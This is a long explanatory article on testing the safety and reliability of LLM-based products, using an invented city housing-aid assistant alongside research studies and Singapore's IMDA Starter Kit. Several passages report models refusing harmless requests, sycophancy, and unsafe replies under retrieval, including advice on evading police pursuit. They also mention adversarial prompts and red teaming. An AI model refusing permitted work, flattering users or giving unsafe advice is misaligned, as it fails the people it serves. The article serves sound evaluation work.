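# Assessing the trustworthiness of applications built on large language models

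## What is assessed: the model, the application and the four kinds of metric

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Most people meet one inside a product, such as a customer-service chatbot or software that drafts a doctor's notes. An LLM application is the whole product, including the model. Its developer must decide whether to release it, restrict it to some users or tasks, or withdraw it. The developer usually has many test scores, which fall into four broad kinds (factual accuracy, toxicity, bias and reliability), but there is no agreed rule for using them to make the decision.

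IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the parts that commonly surround the model. An input filter screens what the user types. A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions. A retrieval step searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Many products also have tools, which are other software the model can operate, and all products have an interface.

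Take an invented case, a city's housing-aid assistant. It answers residents' questions about rent support and recommends some applicants for fast-track review, ahead of the ordinary queue. Its parts are:

- a language model that the city rents from an outside vendor;
- a system prompt telling the model to keep to housing aid, write plainly and pass legal disputes to a caseworker;
- a store of the city's rules, income tables and leaflets, with a retrieval step;
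- an input filter that removes identity numbers, and an output filter that blocks abusive or off-topic replies;
- a tool that reads an applicant's file and writes a recommendation into the caseworkers' queue;
- a chat window on the city's website, under the city's crest, and a separate screen for caseworkers, who take the final decision.

### Why one model behaves differently in two products

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) presents a thought experiment about two clinical products built on the same model. Given a question about a drug interaction, the first product returns the model's first reply, while the second makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The paper argues that behaviour in use depends on the model, what surrounds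 it, and the setting, which includes the users and whoever oversees them. Testing the model alone therefore cannot reveal that behaviour unless the rest stays fixed. The paper also reports a trial with 180 transcripts from three leading models under four sets of instructions. One set, which told the models to help users check the answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another.

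Giving a model retrieved documents to draw on can make a product less safe, even when the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used a classifier to judge the replies. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe replies. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, went from 0.3% unsafe to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain little of this, because only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and Llama's rate was still 7.9% with harmless documents. In one case, a model turned a harmless passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to escape pursuit.

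*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) narrows the finding by controlling exactly which documents five open models received. Unsafe replies were most frequent when one of the documents contained the harmful answer. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three of the models gave unsafe replies about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Unrelated documents produced the fewest unsafe replies. The safest model without documents was also the safest with them, as An and colleagues' results had suggested. But Qwen-2.5-7B, third safest without documents, became the least safe of the five when given documents on the topic. A city that chose between models by their scores without documents would often choose well and occasionally choose badly, and it would have no way of knowing which it had done.

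Other surrounding software has similarly uneven effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs), first directly and then inside three kinds of wrapper. Two of the wrappers lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, sends them out separately and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual scores changed by more than the average. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting wrapper lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

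Some of that is probably a measurement artefact. The splitting step dropped the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions it passed on, and Gringras found that question format alone can shift a score by about 5 to 20 points. Overall, the choice of wrapper explained 0.5% of the variation in results, so the evidence does not show that wrapping a model generally makes it less safe. But it does show that the effect of a particular wrapper on a particular model can't be known without testing the two together.

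The same behaviour can matter more in one product than in another. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's government technology agency, compares a maker of aerospace parts with a companion chatbot. The manufacturer may care little about hateful language, but a wrong technical figure could be dangerous. The chatbot's users can tolerate an occasional invented fact but should never see hateful content.

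### Five ways for one assistant to fail

Factual accuracy covers two qualities, and an output can have one without the other. Factuality means that the output is true. Groundedness means that the documents given to the application support the output, whether or not those documents are right.

Suppose a resident with two children asks the housing-aid assistant about the income limit. It replies that a household of three may earn up to $48,000 a year and cites the city's leaflet. The figure is in the leaflet, but the leaflet is two years old and the council has since raised the limit to $52,000. The answer is grounded in its source but false. If a resident earning $50,000 believes the answer, they will not apply for aid.

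An answer can also be true but ungrounded. The assistant correctly tells her that she has 30 days to appeal against a refusal, but none of the passages it retrieved mentions appeals, and the figure came from the model's training. If the council changes the deadline, a new leaflet may not correct the answer. IMDA puts both faults under one heading, "hallucination and inaccuracy", which is reasonable for a list of risks, but fixing the first fault requires a new leaflet, while fixing the second requires work on retrieval or on the instructions.

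Toxicity is abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful language. For example, "Your income is $900 over the limit, as anyone who can read a table would have seen" is toxic, though it may be accurate and well sourced. Software usually scores toxicity. *TRUSTGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, used Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. It defined toxicity as the kind of rude or unreasonable comment that drives people out of a discussion.

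Bias is systematic unfairness to a group, either in decisions or in how the group is described. For example, two applicants, Anna Miller and Amina Warsame, have the same income, arrears and eviction date, and the city's rules would allow either fast-track review or the ordinary queue for both. The assistant recommends fast-track review for Ms Miller and the ordinary queue for Ms Warsame. Its note on Ms Warsame is courteous and every statement in it is true, so nobody could find the bias by reading that note alone. Reading both notes wouldn't be enough either, because a difference in one pair might be chance. Showing bias takes many such pairs in which the assistant tends to favour the same group.

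Researchers use the word "bias" for different things. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use "fairness" for gaps in accuracy between groups and "bias" for lopsided language, such as linking mathematicians with men. Huang, Yu and colleagues measured bias by comparing how toxic a model's text was for different groups. By that measure, the assistant would show no bias because it is equally polite to everyone.

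Reliability is doing the task correctly across repeated runs and small changes in the input. On Monday the assistant lists the papers that an application needs. On Tuesday a resident asks the same question with "application" misspelled, and the assistant replies that it cannot help and gives the office's phone number. Nothing in Tuesday's reply is false, unsupported, rude or unfair, but the resident doesn't get the list. IMDA separates robustness, which concerns varied or unexpected inputs, from consistency, which concerns repeated runs. Liang and colleagues found that the score of one large model of the time fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when they counted its worst result across small changes such as typing errors.

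### Trust, trustworthiness and the pass mark

Residents may believe the assistant because the city's crest sits above the chat window. This trust is an attitude of the user, whereas trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves reliance for a stated use. The survey *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) draws much the same distinction. A high satisfaction rating is evidence about trust, and the assistant could keep one for months while giving the outdated income limit without anyone noticing. Goh and colleagues worry about unqualified advice from government chatbots partly because people see such chatbots as having authority.

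*LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust* (Murthy and Sanneman, 2025) argues that the confidence scores a system attaches to its own answers capture only one dimension of trust and are not enough to tell users how far to rely on the system.

Turning a quality like fairness into a pass or a fail involves four things that discussions of testing tend to conflate. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with nineteen people who build LLM products, separates them.

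| Term | Meaning | In the housing-aid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality one wants to know about | Fair treatment of applicants for fast-track review |
| Measurement | A procedure that turns the construct into something observable | Testers submit pairs of files that differ only in the surname |
| Metric | A measurement that yields a number | The share of pairs in which the recommendation changes |
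| Threshold | The value at which the product passes or fails | Release only if the share is below 1% |

They call the last of these "criteria". A measurement need not produce a metric. For example, experienced caseworkers could read fifty recommendations and write down what troubles them, which is evidence but not a number. Each step also involves a choice that people could dispute. A team might measure helpfulness by the share of users who finish their task, by satisfaction ratings or by experts' grades, and the three could give different results. A metric has construct validity if it captures the construct it is supposed to capture, and setting a strict threshold does not make a poor metric valid. The 1% threshold in the table is also a judgement about how much unfairness the city will tolerate. It is a hard gate if the city also decides that no good result elsewhere can make up for missing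 it.

Proposals for testing differ largely in which of these steps they omit. Goh and colleagues use a clear metric, the share of safe replies to a set of adversarial prompts, but leave the threshold to each organisation. IMDA also rejects a universal baseline, arguing that a medical diagnosis product needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk. Goh and colleagues add that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor one need not rule out release, since a measure outside the model, such as making users log in, may deter most attacks. Both points are fair, but they don't tell a product team what to do with its score.

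### The model benchmarks of 2022 and 2024

Before 2022, developers chose which tests to run on their models. Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the sixteen core tasks they considered important, and some prominent models had no test in common. Their benchmark, HELM, raised the average to 96.0% for thirty models. For each task, the team measured, where possible, accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, so that a model could no longer look good by excelling on only one of them.

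HELM compared models, and Liang and colleagues said its object was "not a scenario-specific system". They gave every model the same simple prompts to make the comparison meaningful. This made the tests less like real products, whose builders tune the prompt to the model. The choice of prompt can change a score greatly. In HELM, one model scored 79.1% on a multiple-choice test when it was shown each answer option separately and 30.2% when it was shown them all together. Liang and colleagues advised practitioners to choose the tasks and metrics relevant to their own use before reading the results. They published no overall score, and doubted that any one way of combining the metrics could suit everybody.

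*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) set out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness. It used more than thirty datasets to test sixteen models on six of these dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It had no benchmark for the other two, transparency and accountability, which depend heavily on the organisation around a model. More capable models generally did better, but some refused harmless requests because they mistook them for dangerous ones. When models are judged on a safety score alone, such refusals can count in their favour.

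*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same six headings for its own tests, and *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), on small language models, also draws on TrustLLM's dimensions. A table in the second paper shows that an overall score can hide weaknesses in particular areas. It compares versions of one model shrunk by different methods, and the overall score is a plain average of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. One version beats another by 61.41% to 60.45% despite scoring worse on ethics, privacy and robustness, because it scores 54.50% on fairness against the other's 38.43%. That trade-off might be right for the fast-track recommendations but wrong for answering questions about personal files.

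Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven benchmarks of model behaviour and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. A caseworker with a recommendation on the screen needs that help. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. That range is too wide to show that combined scores are worthless, but the estimate is a poor basis for a release decision.

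### The stages of deployment

Model scores still have a use, early on. What counts as good evidence changes as a product moves from a plan to a public service, and for the housing-aid assistant the stages run as follows:

1. Choosing a model: the city compares candidates, and published benchmarks help it to discard weak ones.
2. Building: the team writes the instructions, loads the documents, connects the tool and tests the parts as it goes.
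3. Testing before release: the team tests the complete assistant against thresholds that it set beforehand.
4. Limited release: one district office and a few hundred residents use the assistant while staff read the conversations.
5. Full use with monitoring: anyone in the city can use it, and staff track complaints, errors and the pattern of recommendations.
6. Retesting after a change: the team repeats the relevant tests whenever a part of the assistant changes.

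IMDA concentrates on testing before release, but it also tells teams to repeat the relevant tests after they make improvements. The assistant's team might retest after adopting a new version of the vendor's model or rewriting the system prompt. They might also retest after adding the corrected leaflet with the $52,000 limit, because the old one could still be in the document store.

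## How product teams evaluate now

People who build LLM products tend to work out their own ways of testing them. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed nineteen of these people by video call between February and May 2025. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers and three data scientists, and two worked in marketing. Seven worked at organisations with more than 500 staff, and two at ones with fewer than five. Their products included software that writes up clinical conversations, a legal research tool, voice controls for cars and a question-answering service for municipalities. Most rented a model and built a product around it, as the city does with its housing-aid assistant. They had to judge the whole product, and they could seldom retrain the model if it did badly.

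Published frameworks had not helped the interviewees much. One researcher, who worked on filtering media content, had found plenty of academic frameworks but none that anyone had tested in a product, and she couldn't tell which was best. Her team built its own methods instead. Another interviewee said that some teams release products without evaluating them at all.

### From vibe checks to automated scores

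Van der Maden and colleagues sort what the interviewees do into ten practices. The last three in the table are office work, but whether any testing happens often depends on them.

| Practice | What teams do | Interviewees, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe checks | Try the product informally and go by impression | 12 |
| User feedback | Collect ratings and comments, or watch people use the product | 17 |
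| Expert evaluation | Ask specialists, such as lawyers, to check outputs throughout development | 15 |
| Automated tests | Use benchmark rankings, standard text metrics or LLM judges | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turn a vague aim such as "engaging" into something testable | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Pick measures that colleagues can understand and act on | 14 |
| Systematising | Turn one-off tests into reusable tools | 11 |
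| Alignment | Get colleagues to agree on what they are evaluating | 13 |
| Documentation | Record definitions, test data and the reasons for decisions | 6 |
| Advocacy | Argue for money, time and early involvement | 10 |

In a vibe check, someone building the product types in some requests and judges the replies by feel. Only three of the interviewees could explain their vibe checks at all clearly. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different fictional characters and gave each reply a mark out of ten. She kept orderly records in a large spreadsheet, but based the marks only on her own impression of whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking.

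Another interviewee, who worked on summarisation tools for law enforcement, used vibe checks to decide what to look for. He then generated a larger set of replies with different prompts, models and settings, and gave them to users to rate. This is probably the best use of a vibe check, because a team has to notice a fault before it can write a metric for it.

Collecting user feedback was the most common practice, though several interviewees doubted the value of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many products have. An answer to a legal question can go wrong in several ways, and the team can't tell from a thumbs-down which one occurred. Watching people use the product was more informative. In trials of a voice interface for cars, the engineers sometimes thought a response was a bug when the user was delighted with it.

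Thirteen interviewees had tried automated tests. Some used public rankings to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on a product in use, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Three used LLM judges. A data scientist in content moderation said her team chose the F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier's errors, because it gave colleagues one number to follow even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. Ease of communication is a good reason to present the score, but it doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

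The interviewees also described five challenges, four of which earlier studies had already documented. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on what the evaluation was for. Thirteen struggled to define what to measure and what counted as good, and thirteen struggled to choose a method. Ten ran into practical obstacles, such as results that changed from run to run or experts who cost too much.

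These problems can occur together. One interviewee at a company that makes case-management software held a meeting to agree on what "evaluation" meant, and found that the designers and product managers meant something quite different from the engineers. They eventually agreed to measure groundedness, largely because it met the least objection. If the city's team made the same compromise, the assistant could get a perfect groundedness score while telling residents the outdated $48,000 income limit, because the old leaflet supports that answer.

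### The results-actionability gap

The fifth challenge, which affected seventeen of the nineteen, was that teams had evaluation results but could not turn them into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

Suppose the city's team asks the assistant 50 questions about rent support and finds that the retrieved documents support only 25 of the answers, a groundedness score of 0.5. Different faults could produce this same score. The retrieval step may have fetched the wrong leaflets, or it may have fetched the right ones and the model answered from its training anyway. The instruction to write plainly may also have led the model to leave out conditions, so that its answers no longer matched the rules in the leaflet.

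The team rewrites the system prompt and tests again, and the score rises to 0.54. That is two more correct answers out of fifty, and the rise may be chance, because the model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If the problem was in retrieval, rewording the prompt would not help much. The team could change the retrieval settings next, but a change that improves one kind of answer can make another worse. A real product has more settings than this example. One interviewee described a fault that six things caused together, and finding the cause took a separate set of tests. Testing each component separately is the obvious remedy, if the team has the time and skills.

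The makers of a training-support chatbot in the study gave it to a range of people to try, and a young Black woman told them that it seemed patronising. It hadn't seemed so to them, but they accepted the complaint. Her comment didn't show whether they should change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. The designer of the municipal service had a similar difficulty with scores. He said that it is very hard to improve a product if it scores 4.6 out of ten and nobody knows why.

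At the case-management company, the interviewee asked what the team would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. She also asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, and nobody replied.

This last case differs from the other two, although van der Maden and colleagues give all three the same name. The chatbot's makers wanted to fix the fault but didn't know which part to change. The case-management team had never decided what should happen after a bad score, and a perfect diagnosis would not have settled that. Agreeing on a threshold before the test would have helped the case-management team, as long as somebody had the authority to enforce it, but it would not have helped the chatbot's makers.

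The paper draws three strategies from the teams that coped better. One is to plan the evaluation alongside the product. A data scientist in marketing began by listing the outcomes his team wanted to avoid, derived requirements from them and tied every test to one, so that when a test failed, the team could see which requirement the product had broken. In a simpler version, a team writes down each component's most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could adjust.

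The paper also advises teams to keep a running record of what they learn. Some teams held half-hour weekly meetings to update their criteria, and some asked experts to judge whether an answer was wrong and explain why. The last strategy is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and log whether the team kept or reversed the change.

This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but the evidence for it comes from interviewees' accounts of their own work. One team reported that its evaluation records had saved it weeks. Nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

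Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults that need to be fixed together. Suppose the housing-aid assistant retrieves the wrong leaflets and its prompt also leads the model to leave out conditions. Fixing either fault alone may not change the score, in which case a careful team would undo each fix after testing it.

### What the Microsoft figures mean

Better resources do not remove these problems. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied Microsoft, where product teams have specialists and shared testing tools. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied. Only 182 of the replies covered work on LLMs. The response rate was low partly because the researchers chose to write to anyone who had contributed to a repository containing LLM code, and many of those people may have had little to report.

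Van der Maden and colleagues quote three figures from the survey, and two of them change meaning on the way.

| Figure | As van der Maden and colleagues give it | In Nahar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | The share of effort that teams spend on manual testing | The share of respondents who mentioned spending manual effort |
| 36.3% | The share of teams with proper evaluation mechanisms | The figure beside the statement that many teams lack proper mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently |
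| 46.5% | The share reporting that they choose metrics ad hoc | The figure beside the statement that the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc |

The error matters most for the 36.3%. The retelling implies that nearly two-thirds of teams have no proper way of evaluating their products. In the original, the figure is most naturally read as the share of respondents who recognised that lack as a problem, which is serious but much less alarming. Nahar and colleagues do not print the survey question, so it isn't clear whether respondents were describing their own team or teams in general. The 76.6% also doesn't measure how much time anyone spent. It could include both a respondent who read ten outputs before each release and one who spent all week reading them.

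The survey also asked which practices people had tried. Some 57% had developed their own metrics with help from colleagues and experts, and 29.6% had set up scheduled automated tests. About half (50.6%) had used a language model to grade subjective qualities, but only 33.8% had established clear rubrics and scoring, so some people seem to have had outputs graded without clear criteria. Nearly everyone who had tried a practice liked it, but Nahar and colleagues point out that they didn't test how well any of the practices worked.

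Microsoft did have a common procedure for release. All the interviewed teams gave a new feature to a small group first and gradually expanded it. They also needed approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing an LLM feature, and again after a significant change such as a new model. The case-management company seems to have had no comparable body that could block a release.

The teams used a common procedure but did not share an idea of quality. One interviewee said that deciding what counted as a bug had been the hardest part and had caused many arguments. Another found that engineers expected an LLM benchmark to work like an ordinary software test, in which every case must pass. This interviewee thought 63 failures could be acceptable because they showed the system's limits. Neither view is wrong in itself, but a team that holds both has no agreed threshold for passing.

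### Later surveys

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are LLM products that carry out a task in several steps and often operate other software. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed twenty teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in use or on trial. Fifteen of the twenty teams had no benchmark set of their own and instead compared versions of the product on live users, collected feedback and monitored the product after release. The other five had built test sets for their own tasks, and these sets would be hard to reuse elsewhere.

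In the survey, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages come from only 31 people, so 74% is about 23 people. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% counts everyone who used human checking at all. The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that 74% "depend primarily" on it.

The interviews help explain why people still do so much of the checking. Teams building coding agents can find out within minutes whether the output works, because software can compile and test it. A team building an agent for insurance work may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Some teams spent months collecting and labelling test cases with experts, because their fields were regulated and had no public data.

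A larger survey, Galileo's *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026), draws on more than 500 practitioners at large companies, but Galileo sells evaluation software and so has a commercial interest in the survey's findings.

### Is informal judgement a stopgap?

Van der Maden and colleagues regard this manual, informal testing as a necessary adaptation to how LLMs behave, and want researchers to support it and make it more systematic. They reject the view, which they attribute to earlier work, that teams will stop relying on it once they have better metrics.

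Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people working on software that generates text and surveyed 61 for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022). About half of the survey respondents worked only in universities. Of all the respondents, 77% always or often examined outputs by hand, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. One interviewee read many samples and chose the system that seemed better overall. Zhou and colleagues warned that the people who examine the outputs may not resemble the product's users.

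Their warning fits the patronising chatbot quite well. Its makers had formed their own impression of it, but they were badly placed to notice the fault. Nahar and colleagues also object that manual testing is slow and that teams must repeat it after every change. Some teams at Microsoft had skipped automation to move quickly and later regretted it.

Neither study, however, quite says that metrics should replace judgement. Van der Maden and colleagues quote Zhou and colleagues as describing an "in-between phase", as though manual testing were a stopgap until better metrics arrived. In the original, the phrase comes from one interviewee, who complained that people use every automatic metric they can find. Zhou and colleagues recommended studies with users and clearer accounts of how people analyse outputs by hand. At Microsoft, many teams were combining human and automatic methods. The view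 that van der Maden and colleagues argue against has less support in these studies than their paper suggests.

Their own case rests on four features of LLM products:

- Vendors build models for general use, while each product has a narrow use of its own.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and reasonable people disagree about which ones are good.
- A low score no longer points to the part that needs repair.
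- New evaluation frameworks take more effort to learn than teams think they are worth.

They also note that manual testing has persisted across studies of quite different kinds of organisation. Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents, suggesting that human checking may remain a deliberate part of the design.

The fact that teams still rely on vibe checks is weak evidence that these checks are necessary, because teams would also rely on them if they didn't know how to build anything better. One software engineer said his team had found it hard to work out a good method and had ended up going by feel. None of these studies compared the faults that vibe checks catch with those that metrics catch in the same products, so they can't separate the two explanations. Pan and colleagues' evidence also concerns a different kind of human judgement. An engineer who approves each action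 before an agent carries it out is not doing a vibe check, and her approval can follow a strict procedure.

How much human judgement an evaluation needs depends on the quality being tested. An automatic test can check whether the assistant gives the correct figure for the city's income limit, $52,000. People have to judge whether a refusal sounds patronising, preferably people like those who will receive it. No vibe check can detect the preference for Ms Miller over Ms Warsame, because it shows up only across many pairs of files. The argument of van der Maden and colleagues is strong for tone and usefulness, but much weaker for facts and for bias in decisions.

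None of these samples can show how common a practice is among product teams at large. Van der Maden and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that this may favour people already interested in evaluation. Their result of seventeen out of nineteen shows that the gap exists in both small and large organisations, but not that it affects 89% of the industry. The true picture may be worse, because teams that have given up on testing are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. All of these studies also rely on people's descriptions of their own work, which the researchers did not observe.

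Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, take a middle position by keeping the vibe check and writing down its rules. They surveyed 51 volunteers, mostly technical people who use AI every day, about how they try out models. 82% had vibe-tested a model, 86% had used one that felt very different from its benchmark scores, and 83% were interested in tools to make the process more structured. They then built such a tool for coding questions. It uses a short description of a user to rewrite benchmark questions for that person, and a language model then compares two models' answers by the criteria the person would care about.

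The rewriting could reverse which model won. For a user described as a beginner, one model in a pair won 3% of the comparisons on the original questions and 77% on the personalised ones. It won 6% on questions reworded without the personal details, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. The city could use this method by describing a resident who has just received an eviction notice and rewriting its test questions to match. But the users in this trial were written profiles and the judges were language models, so the city would still need to ask some real residents whether the answers helped.

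## Singapore's Starter Kit: choosing risks and setting a pass mark

At the case-management company, nobody could tell an interviewee whether the team would withdraw its product if it scored badly. IMDA's Starter Kit is meant to make teams decide this before they run any tests. Version 1.0 of these voluntary guidelines appeared in January 2026.

The kit grew out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a 2025 project in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real products. IMDA also ran a public consultation, and more than 60 companies gave feedback. The guidance deals mainly with testing just before release.

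The Starter Kit covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision-making, undesirable content (including toxic and illegal material), data leakage (the release of sensitive information), and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override a product's safety measures. IMDA deals with reliability by telling teams to vary the wording of their test prompts and repeat the tests, rather than by listing it as a separate risk.

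### From a list of uses to a test plan

A team first lists what people will use the product for. IMDA's example is an internal medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care, and of what kind). The team then checks each use against the five risks. A summary could omit a condition or include a made-up one. Triage advice could be based on a misreading of the symptoms, or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients.

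IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less here because the chatbot is internal. That seems a little lenient for a product that handles medical records, since staff in one department may have no right to see the records of another department's patients. But teams are also supposed to run a few simple tests for the risks they rank low, which gives some protection if they rank a risk too low.

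The ranking depends on how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity rises if a product affects people's health or life chances, serves vulnerable people, faces the public or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if users can type anything they like, if the task is complex, or if nobody checks the output. The housing-aid assistant scores high on severity because its users may be facing eviction and it writes into the caseworkers' queue. The caseworkers' final say lowers the likelihood of harm, though by less if they get hundreds of recommendations a day. IMDA warns that a high volume of outputs can weaken human review.

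The next decision is how much to test. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases where the stakes are higher. Teams should repeat the tests and look at the worst run as well as the average. If money is short, they can run the full set once and repeat only part of it, such as the prompts that came close to producing an unsafe reply.

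The team then sets its thresholds, runs the tests and assesses the results. It first tests the whole product as a user would see it (output testing). If the results are poor, the team tests parts such as retrieval or a filter to find the cause (component testing). IMDA recommends some component testing even when the results are good, because a product can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

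After comparing scores with thresholds, the team still has to read the failures, break the scores down by topic or group, and check that the grader wasn't at fault. A product that is 99% accurate may pass, but the remaining 1% could be the dangerous answers.

A startup called CREX used a draft of the kit to choose which risks to focus on. Its software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices, purchase records and electricity bills. The staff identified three main dangers: the software might invent emission figures, a user might manipulate it into reporting zero emissions, and one customer might see another's data. They gave priority to invented figures, because accurate figures are the point of the product.

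According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, a short case study, the company tied the software's answers to a verified database of emission factors, which convert quantities such as units of electricity into carbon emissions. It also had people check the outputs. But it had not yet started formally tracking hallucinations, its most important risk, so it had no failure rate to compare with a threshold. The case study also reports that some features now take 18 hours to develop instead of 18 months, which may well be true but isn't evidence that the emission figures are right.

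### Hard gates and comparative thresholds

Since IMDA rejects a universal baseline, each organisation sets its own thresholds. They are of two kinds, hard gates and comparative thresholds.

Some hard gates allow no failures in a benchmark test. The kit applies this limit to content such as child sexual abuse material, terrorism and self-harm. If the product fails once, the team fixes the fault and retests until the product passes. IMDA also counts thresholds set by regulation as hard gates, and these can allow some failures. Its example is a rule requiring a fraud-detection system to be 95% accurate.

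Comparative thresholds apply wherever there is no obvious absolute limit. The kit offers five bases for comparison, and each has a drawback when applied to the housing-aid assistant.

| Basis | The assistant passes if | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | It states the income limit correctly at least as often as the city's phone staff | The city may never have measured its staff |
| Similar products | It does at least as well as other cities' assistants | Public rankings mostly cover models, not products |
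| Base model | It gives unsafe replies no more often than the vendor's model does alone | A poor model sets a low bar |
| Previous version | It does at least as well as the version it replaces | A first release has no previous version |
| Quick sample test | It meets a mark that the team chose after trying a few prompts | The product's own performance influences the mark |

The comparison with the base model is probably the most useful for a first release. An, Zhang and Dredze found that adding harmless documents made some models less safe, a problem this comparison would have exposed.

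Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's government technology agency built for other public bodies, combines both kinds of limit. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate replies, in categories that include security, specialised advice and political content. By default, a chatbot passes if 95% of its replies are safe, though agencies can change that figure. The reasoning is that most users are harmless, a few are skilled and persistent, and no product can resist every attack. But according to IMDA, even one reply that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens calls for investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

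### What a pass mark proves

A chatbot can fail 80 of the 1,600 Litmus prompts, or 5 per cent, and still pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are. Eighty answers telling people to ignore an eviction notice would be far worse than 80 mildly embarrassing remarks about politicians. The hard gates are meant to separate serious failures from minor ones, but they work only if somebody reads the failed answers.

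The score is also an estimate. If the 1,600 prompts were a random sample of some larger set, a chatbot with exactly 80 failures could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 6%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, the agency would need to see 65 failures or fewer.

A perfect score is also an estimate. If a product fails a proportion *p* of the time, its chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

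| Independent tests, all passed | True failure rate could still be as high as about |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the housing-aid assistant answered all 300 test questions correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At 2,000 questions a week, that would mean 20 wrong answers. To bring this upper limit down to two a week, the city would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

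IMDA's suggested minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic is enough to find common faults, but it provides very weak evidence for a hard gate. A product that passes 50 out of 50 prompts about self-harm could still give a dangerous reply to about one in 17 such prompts.

The kit warns that benchmarks miss rare faults, but it understates how many prompts are needed to find them. It says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). By the formula above, the answer is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only about 63%. The correction supports IMDA's case that teams can't find rare faults by sheer volume and have to look for them, for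 example through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the product fail.

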